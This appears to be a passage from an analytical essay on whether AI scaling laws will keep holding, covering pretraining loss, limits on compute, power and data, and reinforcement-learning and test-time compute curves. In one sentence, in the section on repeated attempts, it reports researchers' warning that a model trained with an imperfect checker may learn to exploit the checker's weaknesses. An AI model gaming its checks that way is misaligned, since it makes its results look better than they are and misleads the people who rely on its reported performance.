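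Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a small number of underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in scores among about 100 public models. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those factors. Plotted against the factors, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that the researchers could predict from smaller models. Scores on simple benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks by itself as an agent. Abilities are therefore related to one another and more predictable than a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's post might suppose. However, someone still has to fit a separate curve for each task, which is impossible when every available model scores zero.

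Averaging also doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, and models stayed near chance on it up to about 10^22 FLOP. An average is smooth only if its tasks cover a wide range of difficulty, and even then a forecast of the average doesn't show which abilities will come next. The average may be enough for an investor, but someone who wants to know whether the next model could design a pathogen needs a forecast for that ability.

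### A million times the compute to halve the loss

Even where abilities do follow loss, reaching them may take too much compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in the Forethought essay "The Scaling Paradox", noting that halving the loss on Kaplan and colleagues' compute chart takes about a million times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the compute it requires rises that steeply. Ord sees the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

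Ord also argues that gains in ability have taken large increases in compute. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times the training compute of the one before. In most areas of life, we'd expect some improvement from using 70 times the resources. More efficient algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but according to Ord, they haven't changed how steeply the compute requirement rises with each further improvement.

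The usual reply is that a small fall in loss can mean a large gain in ability. The figure of a million times the compute to halve the loss also depends heavily on the choice of measure. Halving the loss from 6 nats to 3 cuts perplexity about twentyfold, from 403 to 20. If we count only the reducible loss, the Chinchilla formula gives a halving for about 90 times the compute. Under the same formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94 nats, because the floor is 1.69. A floor bends the compute curve away from a straight line on a log-log chart, even when the reducible loss falls steadily. Ord takes this bend in the Chinchilla paper's curve as a sign of even worse scaling, but the floor alone could produce it.

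The 50-token example shows that a small drop in loss can greatly improve ability, but it also supports Ord. If the loss on the answer fell with compute as reducible loss does in the Chinchilla formula when developers divide compute well between model size and training data, raising the success rate from 0.5% to 60% would take about four million times as much compute. The jump looks sudden only because the chart has a logarithmic axis. Loss on a particular task can fall much faster than the average over all text, as it must have done for GPT-3's arithmetic, and no general exchange rate between loss and ability is known. The reply therefore shows that large gains in ability are possible when loss falls a little, but not that they will happen or how much compute they would take.

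Ord accepts that AI's effects on the world may scale much better than the technical measures do. He thinks early enthusiasts such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed because spending could still increase so much, and because a system that could do most human work would be worth an enormous cost. If each model earned enough to pay for the next one, developers could keep scaling even though loss falls very slowly as compute grows. But a model's earnings depend on its abilities, which scaling laws don't predict.

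### Better scores from the same pretraining compute

Epoch AI's index of capabilities shows that progress on benchmarks has been faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected in 2024 that models could learn only the tasks represented in their training text. If that were true, abilities should have levelled off instead as developers used up the available text.

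*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much of this progress came from larger pretraining runs. The researchers collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of which had received further training after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, as a measure of what developers could attain with that much compute. They then fitted this boundary to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next.

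On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the boundary hardly moved. At most about 4% of the newer models scored above it, compared with an expected 2%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so later models did better than earlier ones with the same pretraining compute.

The most likely explanation is the training that developers add after pretraining. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but were far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether leading models had seen the problems of AIME 2025, a competition for secondary-school students, before being tested on them, and found no clear evidence that this had inflated the scores. So the models were probably solving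 problems they had not seen, which is evidence against the strictest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's idea. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, because AIME problems resemble those of earlier years, many of which are in the training text.

These gains count heavily against predictions of stagnation in 2024, but they don't confirm a law of pretraining scale. Developers were also improving their training text and algorithms, and using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and test-time compute, which lets it work longer on each question. We can't tell from a rising score how much each change contributed. Extending a line fitted to the scores means assuming that developers will keep finding improvements of this kind, which is different from assuming that the loss curve will continue.

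Pretraining scale still seems to matter. Within each period, Zhang and colleagues found that the attainable score rose with compute along an S-shaped curve. This curve was much more regular than the scores of models fresh from pretraining, where a model with more compute often did worse than one with less. But replacing the curve with a flat line, which ignores compute, raised the average calibration error on newer models only from 2.2% to 3.6%. They also tested each curve only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they tested whether the relation lasts over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

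To isolate the effect of pretraining, a developer could give the same additional training to models of several sizes that were pretrained on the same text. If larger models gained more from it, larger pretraining runs would be more useful than the models' scores before the additional training suggest. If larger models gained less, recent progress would be an even weaker guide to what another thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would bring.

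## Can compute and data grow by many more orders of magnitude?

The loss curve is useful to developers only while they can get the chips, electricity, money and text to move further along it. Another three orders of magnitude of training compute look possible around 2030, but spending would have to keep growing at a rate that the world economy can't support for long. Another six would require several times the generating capacity of the United States. Developers could run short of good text before they reach either level of compute.

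### Three and six orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4

In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the model, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold each year from July 2025, it would reach 5 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029 and 5 × 10^32 in early 2034.

Developers may already be behind that schedule, which requires a run of about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times Grok 4's, by September 2026. Nobody has announced one. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Developers could have trained larger models without saying so, and outside estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. For example, Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26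 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 speculative. If growth had restarted from Grok 4's level only in September 2026, both dates would be about 14 months later.

The table shows roughly what each step would take. It includes 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the scale that Epoch AI considered likely to be feasible by 2030.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Date at 5 times a year | Power | Cost of data centres | Text at 20 tokens per parameter |
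|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | July 2025 | | | 41 trillion tokens |
| 2 × 10^29 | spring 2029 | 6 GW | $190 billion | 820 trillion |
| 5 × 10^29 | late 2029 | 15 GW | $480 billion | 1,300 trillion |
| 5 × 10^32 | early 2034 | 5,200 GW | $86 trillion | 41,000 trillion |

The 6 GW figure comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Each chip takes about 1,700 watts including cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama 3's.

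The costs are scaled up from a New Carlisle data centre that Epoch AI lists at 1.1 GW and $35 billion. In the last row, chips keep improving at the rates Epoch AI has measured, which are 28% a year in work per watt and 49% a year in performance per dollar. Even so, 5,200 GW is more than four times the combined capacity of all power stations in the United States.

### Electricity, chips and delays

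Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how large a run each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Text, images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays during training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A training run three orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's is within the first three ranges and below the fourth, and a run six orders larger is above all four. The supply of electricity and chips can keep growing after 2030, so the ranges don't rule out the larger run at a later date.

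Epoch AI's best guess was that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 GW of electricity for one training run by 2030. It would have to spread the work over several regions, because a single campus would probably get no more than 5 GW. The 15 GW in the table would therefore be hard to reach. Companies could build more gas or solar plants in less than two years, but new transmission lines typically take about ten, and new plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid.

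A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP also needs almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent, about as many as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, one site could hold 20 million by about the start of 2029. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, would be behind that pace.

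Delays also limit training, and buying more chips doesn't remove them. A model must finish one batch of text before it starts the next. Within each batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, and every layer adds a small wait. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens and a wait of 120 microseconds per layer. Under those assumptions, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters, and the run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Each batch would have to take about a tenth of a second. Slower links between servers reduce the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

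Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data between chips starts to limit training beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP, only 40 times Grok 4's compute, and puts the absolute limit at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Larger batches might overcome both limits, but batches beyond a certain size make training less efficient, and nobody knows how far that size can rise as models grow.

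### Who would pay?

A training run costs less than the data centre and chips it uses, because the company can use them again. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars each. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year. If costs grow at that rate from $500 million, a run with a thousand times the compute would cost about $110 billion, and one with a million times would cost about $23 trillion.

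The leading companies have grown so fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If two companies started with a fifth of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

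To keep their compute growing fourfold a year at that point, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. You's forecast was that spending would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. So a projection of compute past about 2030 assumes that the models will be valuable enough to justify the spending.

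Slower growth in spending would greatly delay progress but not stop it. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew only that fast, increasing it by three orders of magnitude would take seven and a half years instead of a little over four. If spending stopped growing and only the performance per dollar of chips improved, the same increase would take about 17 years.

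In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute to 2030 and found that the growth of its compute would slow from about 2028. They estimated how this would affect the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete half the time. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. They estimated that the slowdown would delay AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. This result depends on the assumption, which they call contestable, that compute is what limits research on algorithms. If AI systems could do that research much better with the same compute, the delay would be shorter.

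Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth can feasibly stay on trend until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Investor sentiment can change much faster than electricity supply, and studies of physical limits cannot predict when it will change.

### How much text is there?

Under the Chinchilla rule, training with 100 times the compute requires 10 times the text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that developers will be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train models on more text than the rule recommends.

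Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, excluding duplicates. Counting only text in existing archives could lower the figure to 100 trillion, and including private text could raise it to 3,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, 150 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold each year, developers would reach that scale in the second half of 2028.

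But much of the web isn't worth training on. FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, contains only about 15% of the tokens its developers started with. The same share of the 500 trillion would be 75 trillion tokens, enough for only 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a little over three times Grok 4's compute. Developers who train small models on extra text will run out even sooner. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute would need 129 trillion tokens.

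A developer that runs out of text can still make its model larger, but the extra compute improves the model much less. With 5 × 10^29 FLOP and only 75 trillion tokens, each read once, it would have to train a model with 1.1 quadrillion parameters, for which the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.747 nats. With unlimited text, it could reach the same loss with about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, so the shortage wastes almost 98% of the compute. With the full 500 trillion tokens, the developer would need less than three times the compute that it would need with unlimited text. The formula is far outside its fitted range here, but the comparison suggests that the benefit of more compute depends heavily on how much of the web is good enough to use.

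Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that developers never literally run out of data, because they can always get more at a higher price. They expected copyright holders to demand payment. Epoch AI thought copyright was unlikely to reduce the total volume of text much, though it could affect books and respected news outlets, which are among the best sources.

### Using the same text more than once

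Developers can also train on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each additional pass, so ten passes over a dataset improve it less than one pass over a dataset ten times larger. By the later passes, the model has already learned the patterns that were easiest to pick up, and it increasingly memorizes the exact wording of the text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on new text levels off and can start to rise.

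*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies the gain from spending far more compute on a fixed amount of text. The researchers repeated the text and used regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training data. With suitable regularization, the loss fell as a power law in model size. They estimated the floor of that curve, the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. Combining the predictions of several independently trained models gave a lower floor than a single model could reach at any size. With all the techniques together, they needed 5.17 times less text than their baseline to reach the same floor.

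If the same gain held for the 75 trillion tokens, they would be worth almost 390 trillion. At the Chinchilla ratio, that is enough for a training run with 27 times the compute. The researchers' scaling laws predict that the gain persists with more text, but they measured it with 200 million tokens. Applying it to 75 trillion means extrapolating by a factor of 375,000, further than any loss forecast that developers have verified. Having to run several models at once seems less of a problem, because the researchers trained a single model to imitate the combined ones, and it kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of the size.

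### Can video replace text?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that new sources could increase the supply of data by another order of magnitude or two. Their example was YouTube, which has 150 billion minutes of video. If somebody spoke throughout at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to about 32 trillion tokens, roughly twice the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. But much of YouTube is music, still images or video game footage, so they expected the real total to be far below 15 trillion, and thought removing duplicates and poor material would cut it by at least another factor of ten. Their argument holds up well for transcripts.

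Epoch AI reached a much larger figure by also counting images and video. It estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and about 10 trillion seconds of video, close to Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 9 trillion seconds for YouTube alone. Counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. The result depends heavily on that conversion rate. Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible and called this an extremely rough guess.

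Even with a better conversion rate between video and text tokens, we wouldn't know whether training on video improves a model's predictions of text. A model could learn a lot about how objects move without getting better at following a legal argument. Epoch AI notes that research on this kind of transfer is scarce. The Chinchilla formula doesn't help, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to text.

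### Can models write their own training text?

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training other models. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that developers were using it to fill particular gaps, such as those in mathematics, code and languages with little written material, and that it could not simply replace human text in bulk. They accepted that programs such as AlphaZero had learned board games by playing against themselves, but most uses of language lack the fixed rules and clear winner of a game.

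Epoch AI was more hopeful because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write thousands of programs, test them and keep only those that work. The tests add information the model lacked, so the selected programs can be better training material than the model's usual output. Essays and historical explanations can't be tested this way. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) lists this lack of tests among its main objections to synthetic data, along with model-written text being less varied than text from people.

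The compute needed to generate the text may be affordable. Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a new model with ten times the compute of its current one:

1. If the current model reasons step by step, it uses about ten times as much compute for each answer. Epoch AI had estimated earlier that this improves the answers about as much as ten times the training compute would.
2. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters as the current one. Call its size N and its dataset D.
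3. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The current model has N/3.2 parameters and does ten times the usual work, so writing the dataset takes about 2 × (N/3.2) × 10 × D, or roughly 6ND operations.
4. Training the new model also takes 6ND, so the total compute only doubles.

If this worked in general, text would no longer be a hard limit, because developers could use more compute to generate more of it. Epoch AI called the idea very speculative and left synthetic data out of its estimates. As of August 2024, it had not seen anyone apply such a method successfully to pretraining at the largest scale. Training on too much generated text also risks model collapse, in which models stagnate or get worse.

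Meta used synthetic data in Llama 3.1 for long documents, less common languages and the use of software tools, which is the kind of gap-filling that Narayanan and Kapoor described. They were right about how developers used synthetic data at the time, but that is little evidence of what better checking of the data could achieve. Success in mathematics or code would not justify extending the scaling curve for loss on ordinary text either.

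### Did the market keep models small?

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected customers' demand for cheaper models to limit model size. For about a year they seemed to be right, since OpenAI followed the very large GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which used less training compute. *Transformer* attributes the pause in growth to a shortage of chips and to cheaper gains from reasoning training. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

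Developers have since gone back to building larger models. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that xAI has finished training a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times the size of the one it was then offering. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said in July that the next model would have 2 trillion parameters and run at nearly the same speed. Anthropic also seems to have built a larger model, judging by price, which is a rough guide to size. It priced Claude Mythos Preview at five times the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, although scarce chips could explain part of the difference.

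Customers have paid a lot for more capable models since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they thought cost, not capability, was holding back adoption. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand was growing especially fast for coding and agents. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

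Developers still face pressure to make models cheap to run. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Revenue from this demand helps fund larger training runs, but the chips that serve customers are unavailable for training, so a company could have the money for a much larger run and still postpone it.

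## Do reinforcement learning and test-time compute follow scaling laws?

Developers now use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining and for letting finished models work longer on each question. The Chinchilla formula covers neither. Researchers have fitted smooth curves to both, but these curves cover a much narrower range of compute than the pretraining ones. For reinforcement learning on language models, the published forecasts whose extrapolation distance is known reach only two or three times the compute used in the fit.

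### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model writes a group of answers, often 16, to the same problem. A program checks each answer, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

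Researchers usually measure progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Unlike a loss, a pass rate can't go above 100%, so it can't rise in a straight line for long. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute raises it from 20% to 80%. A straight line would put it at 140% after the next hundredfold increase. On an S-shaped curve, each hundredfold increase could instead multiply the odds of success by the same factor. The odds rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so they would next reach 64:1, a pass rate of 98.5%. The gain would shrink from 60 percentage points to 18.5, even though the odds improve as fast as before.

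Loss and pass rate both have limits, but loss approaches its limit slowly. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute removes only about half of the reducible loss. A pass rate can rise from nearly zero to nearly 100% within a few orders of magnitude of compute. The test can then no longer measure improvement, so researchers have to start a new curve on harder problems.

### A forecast from the first half of a run

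The most detailed public study comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and fitted the pass rate R to compute C with an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. In one of the paper's comparisons, B was about 2 for its best recipe. At that value, a model has made 1% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so nearly all of the gain occurs over two orders of magnitude of compute.

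Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they tested it on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the pass rate followed the extrapolation closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000, and the match was again close.

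These extrapolations are short, at 0.3 and 0.45 orders of magnitude. They are also easier than the pretraining forecasts, which predicted a large model's loss from smaller models, whereas Khatri and colleagues had already watched the same model improve for half of its training. Their fit excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rose almost linearly, so it covered about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

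The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling, the usual formula for pretraining, to the 8-billion-parameter run. Fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%. The first power-law fit therefore implied that the model would eventually master the problems, but about a third of attempts still failed. The comparison slightly favours the S-shaped curve because the search for its ceiling covered only values from 45% to 80%, though the best value was well inside that range.

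The ceiling applies to one model and one training recipe, so a developer can't tell from one run how far reinforcement learning can go in general. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the recipe. Allowing longer answers also raised it, and the mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that were ahead at small compute budgets had lower ceilings, and the original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

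*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models generally learn more efficiently. For models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the loss on mathematics problems like those in training fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

### A line or an S?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps very well, with an average R² above 0.99. The later scores were closer to the straight line when all the training problems were mathematical, but with 5,000 coding problems added to the training set, they levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts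 for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the two curves are hard to tell apart. In their simplified model, training shifts probability toward reasoning strategies that work. Both curves approximate a short stretch of this training well, with an error that grows at most as the square of the stretch's length. Either curve should therefore fit a short run closely, even if the other is right, so a close fit to such a run can't show whether a ceiling is near.

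Companies have reported improvement over longer training runs, but with less detail. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters. Over thousands of training steps, its scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the line for mathematics and science joins several runs. When training collapsed, or a better pretrained model became available, the team taught a fresh model to imitate successful answers from the earlier run and continued from there. The team also raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Longer answers take more compute, so a thousand late steps can use far more than a thousand early ones. The results are good evidence that a capable team can keep a model improving, but they don't isolate how much scores improve with added compute.

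Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) likewise reports that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that it improves smoothly on tasks outside the training set. The paper gives no figures for the range of compute, so it's impossible to tell how much this adds to the evidence.

The longest tested extrapolations come from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score extrapolated poorly because games award points unevenly. So they compared every pair of trained networks on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo has no ceiling, and it rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase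 in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a network trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it about 80% of the time. The forecasts held for up to 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit them.

This suggests that part of the difficulty with reinforcement learning comes from how performance is measured. However, Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute, although the overall trend hid this. They argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. Customers also can't use a rating based on wins to predict how often a model will answer correctly.

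### Letting a model think longer

A model can use more test-time compute on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, making several attempts, or running several copies in parallel.

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against the compute used for reasoning. The compute axis has no numbers, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that it covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. Over that range, o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80%. Ord finds much the same slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, scores level off lower. Even where the slope is the same, it was measured through the middle of a test's score range and is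 little evidence of what the next two orders of magnitude would bring.

Later models have reached the same scores with much less reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. A developer therefore can't use one model's curve of score against tokens to forecast how much reasoning the next model will need.

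### When trying again stops helping

Making repeated attempts seems to be the easiest way to use more compute. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will probably succeed at least once in several thousand, but someone or something must then identify the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs with no false positives. Most programs are checked with tests, which an incorrect program can pass.

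Narayanan studied this problem with Stroebl and Kapoor in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write at least 200 solutions (1,000 for one weak model) to each HumanEval programming task, accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and then checked the accepted solutions with a much more thorough set of tests. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

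For example, suppose a model attempts 100 problems. On 60 easy ones, each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and the tests catch every mistake. On 40 hard ones, each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. The model stops at the first solution that passes. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong solution that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Correct solutions | Accepted bugs | Correct minus bugs |
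|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 4.6 | 49.1 |
| 6 | 61.2 | 8.5 | 52.7 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 12.8 | 50.3 |
| 100 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 36.1 |

The number of correct solutions never falls with more attempts, but it can't go above 68, because four out of five accepted solutions to the hard problems are wrong. A stronger model that solves 70 problems at the first attempt will always be ahead. If bugs count against the score, the best limit is about six attempts. By then nearly all the easy problems are solved, and further attempts mostly add bugs. With a perfect checker, the same model would eventually solve all 100 problems.

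Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Once they assigned a penalty to bugs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. If bugs aren't penalized, the curve flattens but doesn't fall. They explicitly excluded the training that produced o1 and its successors from this result. But they warn that a model trained with an imperfect checker may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses, so better checkers matter for reinforcement learning too.

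Reinforcement learning can also change how well a model does with repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that training often led a model to solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The gains from reinforcement learning and test-time compute can't simply be added together.

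### Were the early gains a one-off?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning has looked efficient only because developers started with so little of it. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, which is roughly half the slope for longer reasoning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the training compute, compared with 100 times the test-time compute. A later OpenAI chart, which includes o3, shows a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

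The effect of scaling up reinforcement learning on total training compute depends on the starting point. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase would raise the total by only 9%. A second would make reinforcement learning as large as pretraining and raise the total by 82%. A third would multiply the total by 5.5, and each one after that would multiply it by nearly ten. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggests that the model's reinforcement learning already used as much compute as its pretraining. Ord concluded that October that other developers might be able to make only one more tenfold increase without adding much to total compute.

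Ord also estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. This estimate is much less certain. It combines the slopes from OpenAI's charts with other researchers' estimates of how much test-time compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, and Ord presents it as an educated guess.

Epoch AI accepts much of the argument but doubts the 10,000 figure, since it rests on a few points read from charts with unlabelled axes. Better methods can also steepen the curve. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. If developers could double the slope at large scale, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls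 very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so expensive reasoning may become cheaper. It cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate this fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

The point about the low base still holds despite these replies, because it depends on the sizes of the two budgets and not on the slope. Better recipes could make further reinforcement learning worth its full cost, but progress would depend on finding those recipes as well as on buying compute. Benchmark scores have kept rising since Ord wrote, but other things have changed besides the amount of reinforcement learning.

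### A new and shorter record

The table shows how far each of these curves goes. The ranges for OpenAI's models are Ord's readings of its charts.

| Source | Compute varied | Measure | Range (orders of magnitude) | Longest tested forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | reinforcement learning | pass rate | 1.8 | 2 times the compute |
| Khatri and colleagues, mixture of experts | reinforcement learning | pass rate | about 1.5 | 2.8 times |
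| Cheng and colleagues | reinforcement learning | benchmark scores | not comparable | nearly 2 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | reinforcement learning in games | Elo | about 4 | 100 times |
| OpenAI, o1 and o3 | reinforcement learning | AIME score | about 4 | none reported |
| OpenAI, o1 | longer reasoning | AIME score | about 2 | none reported |

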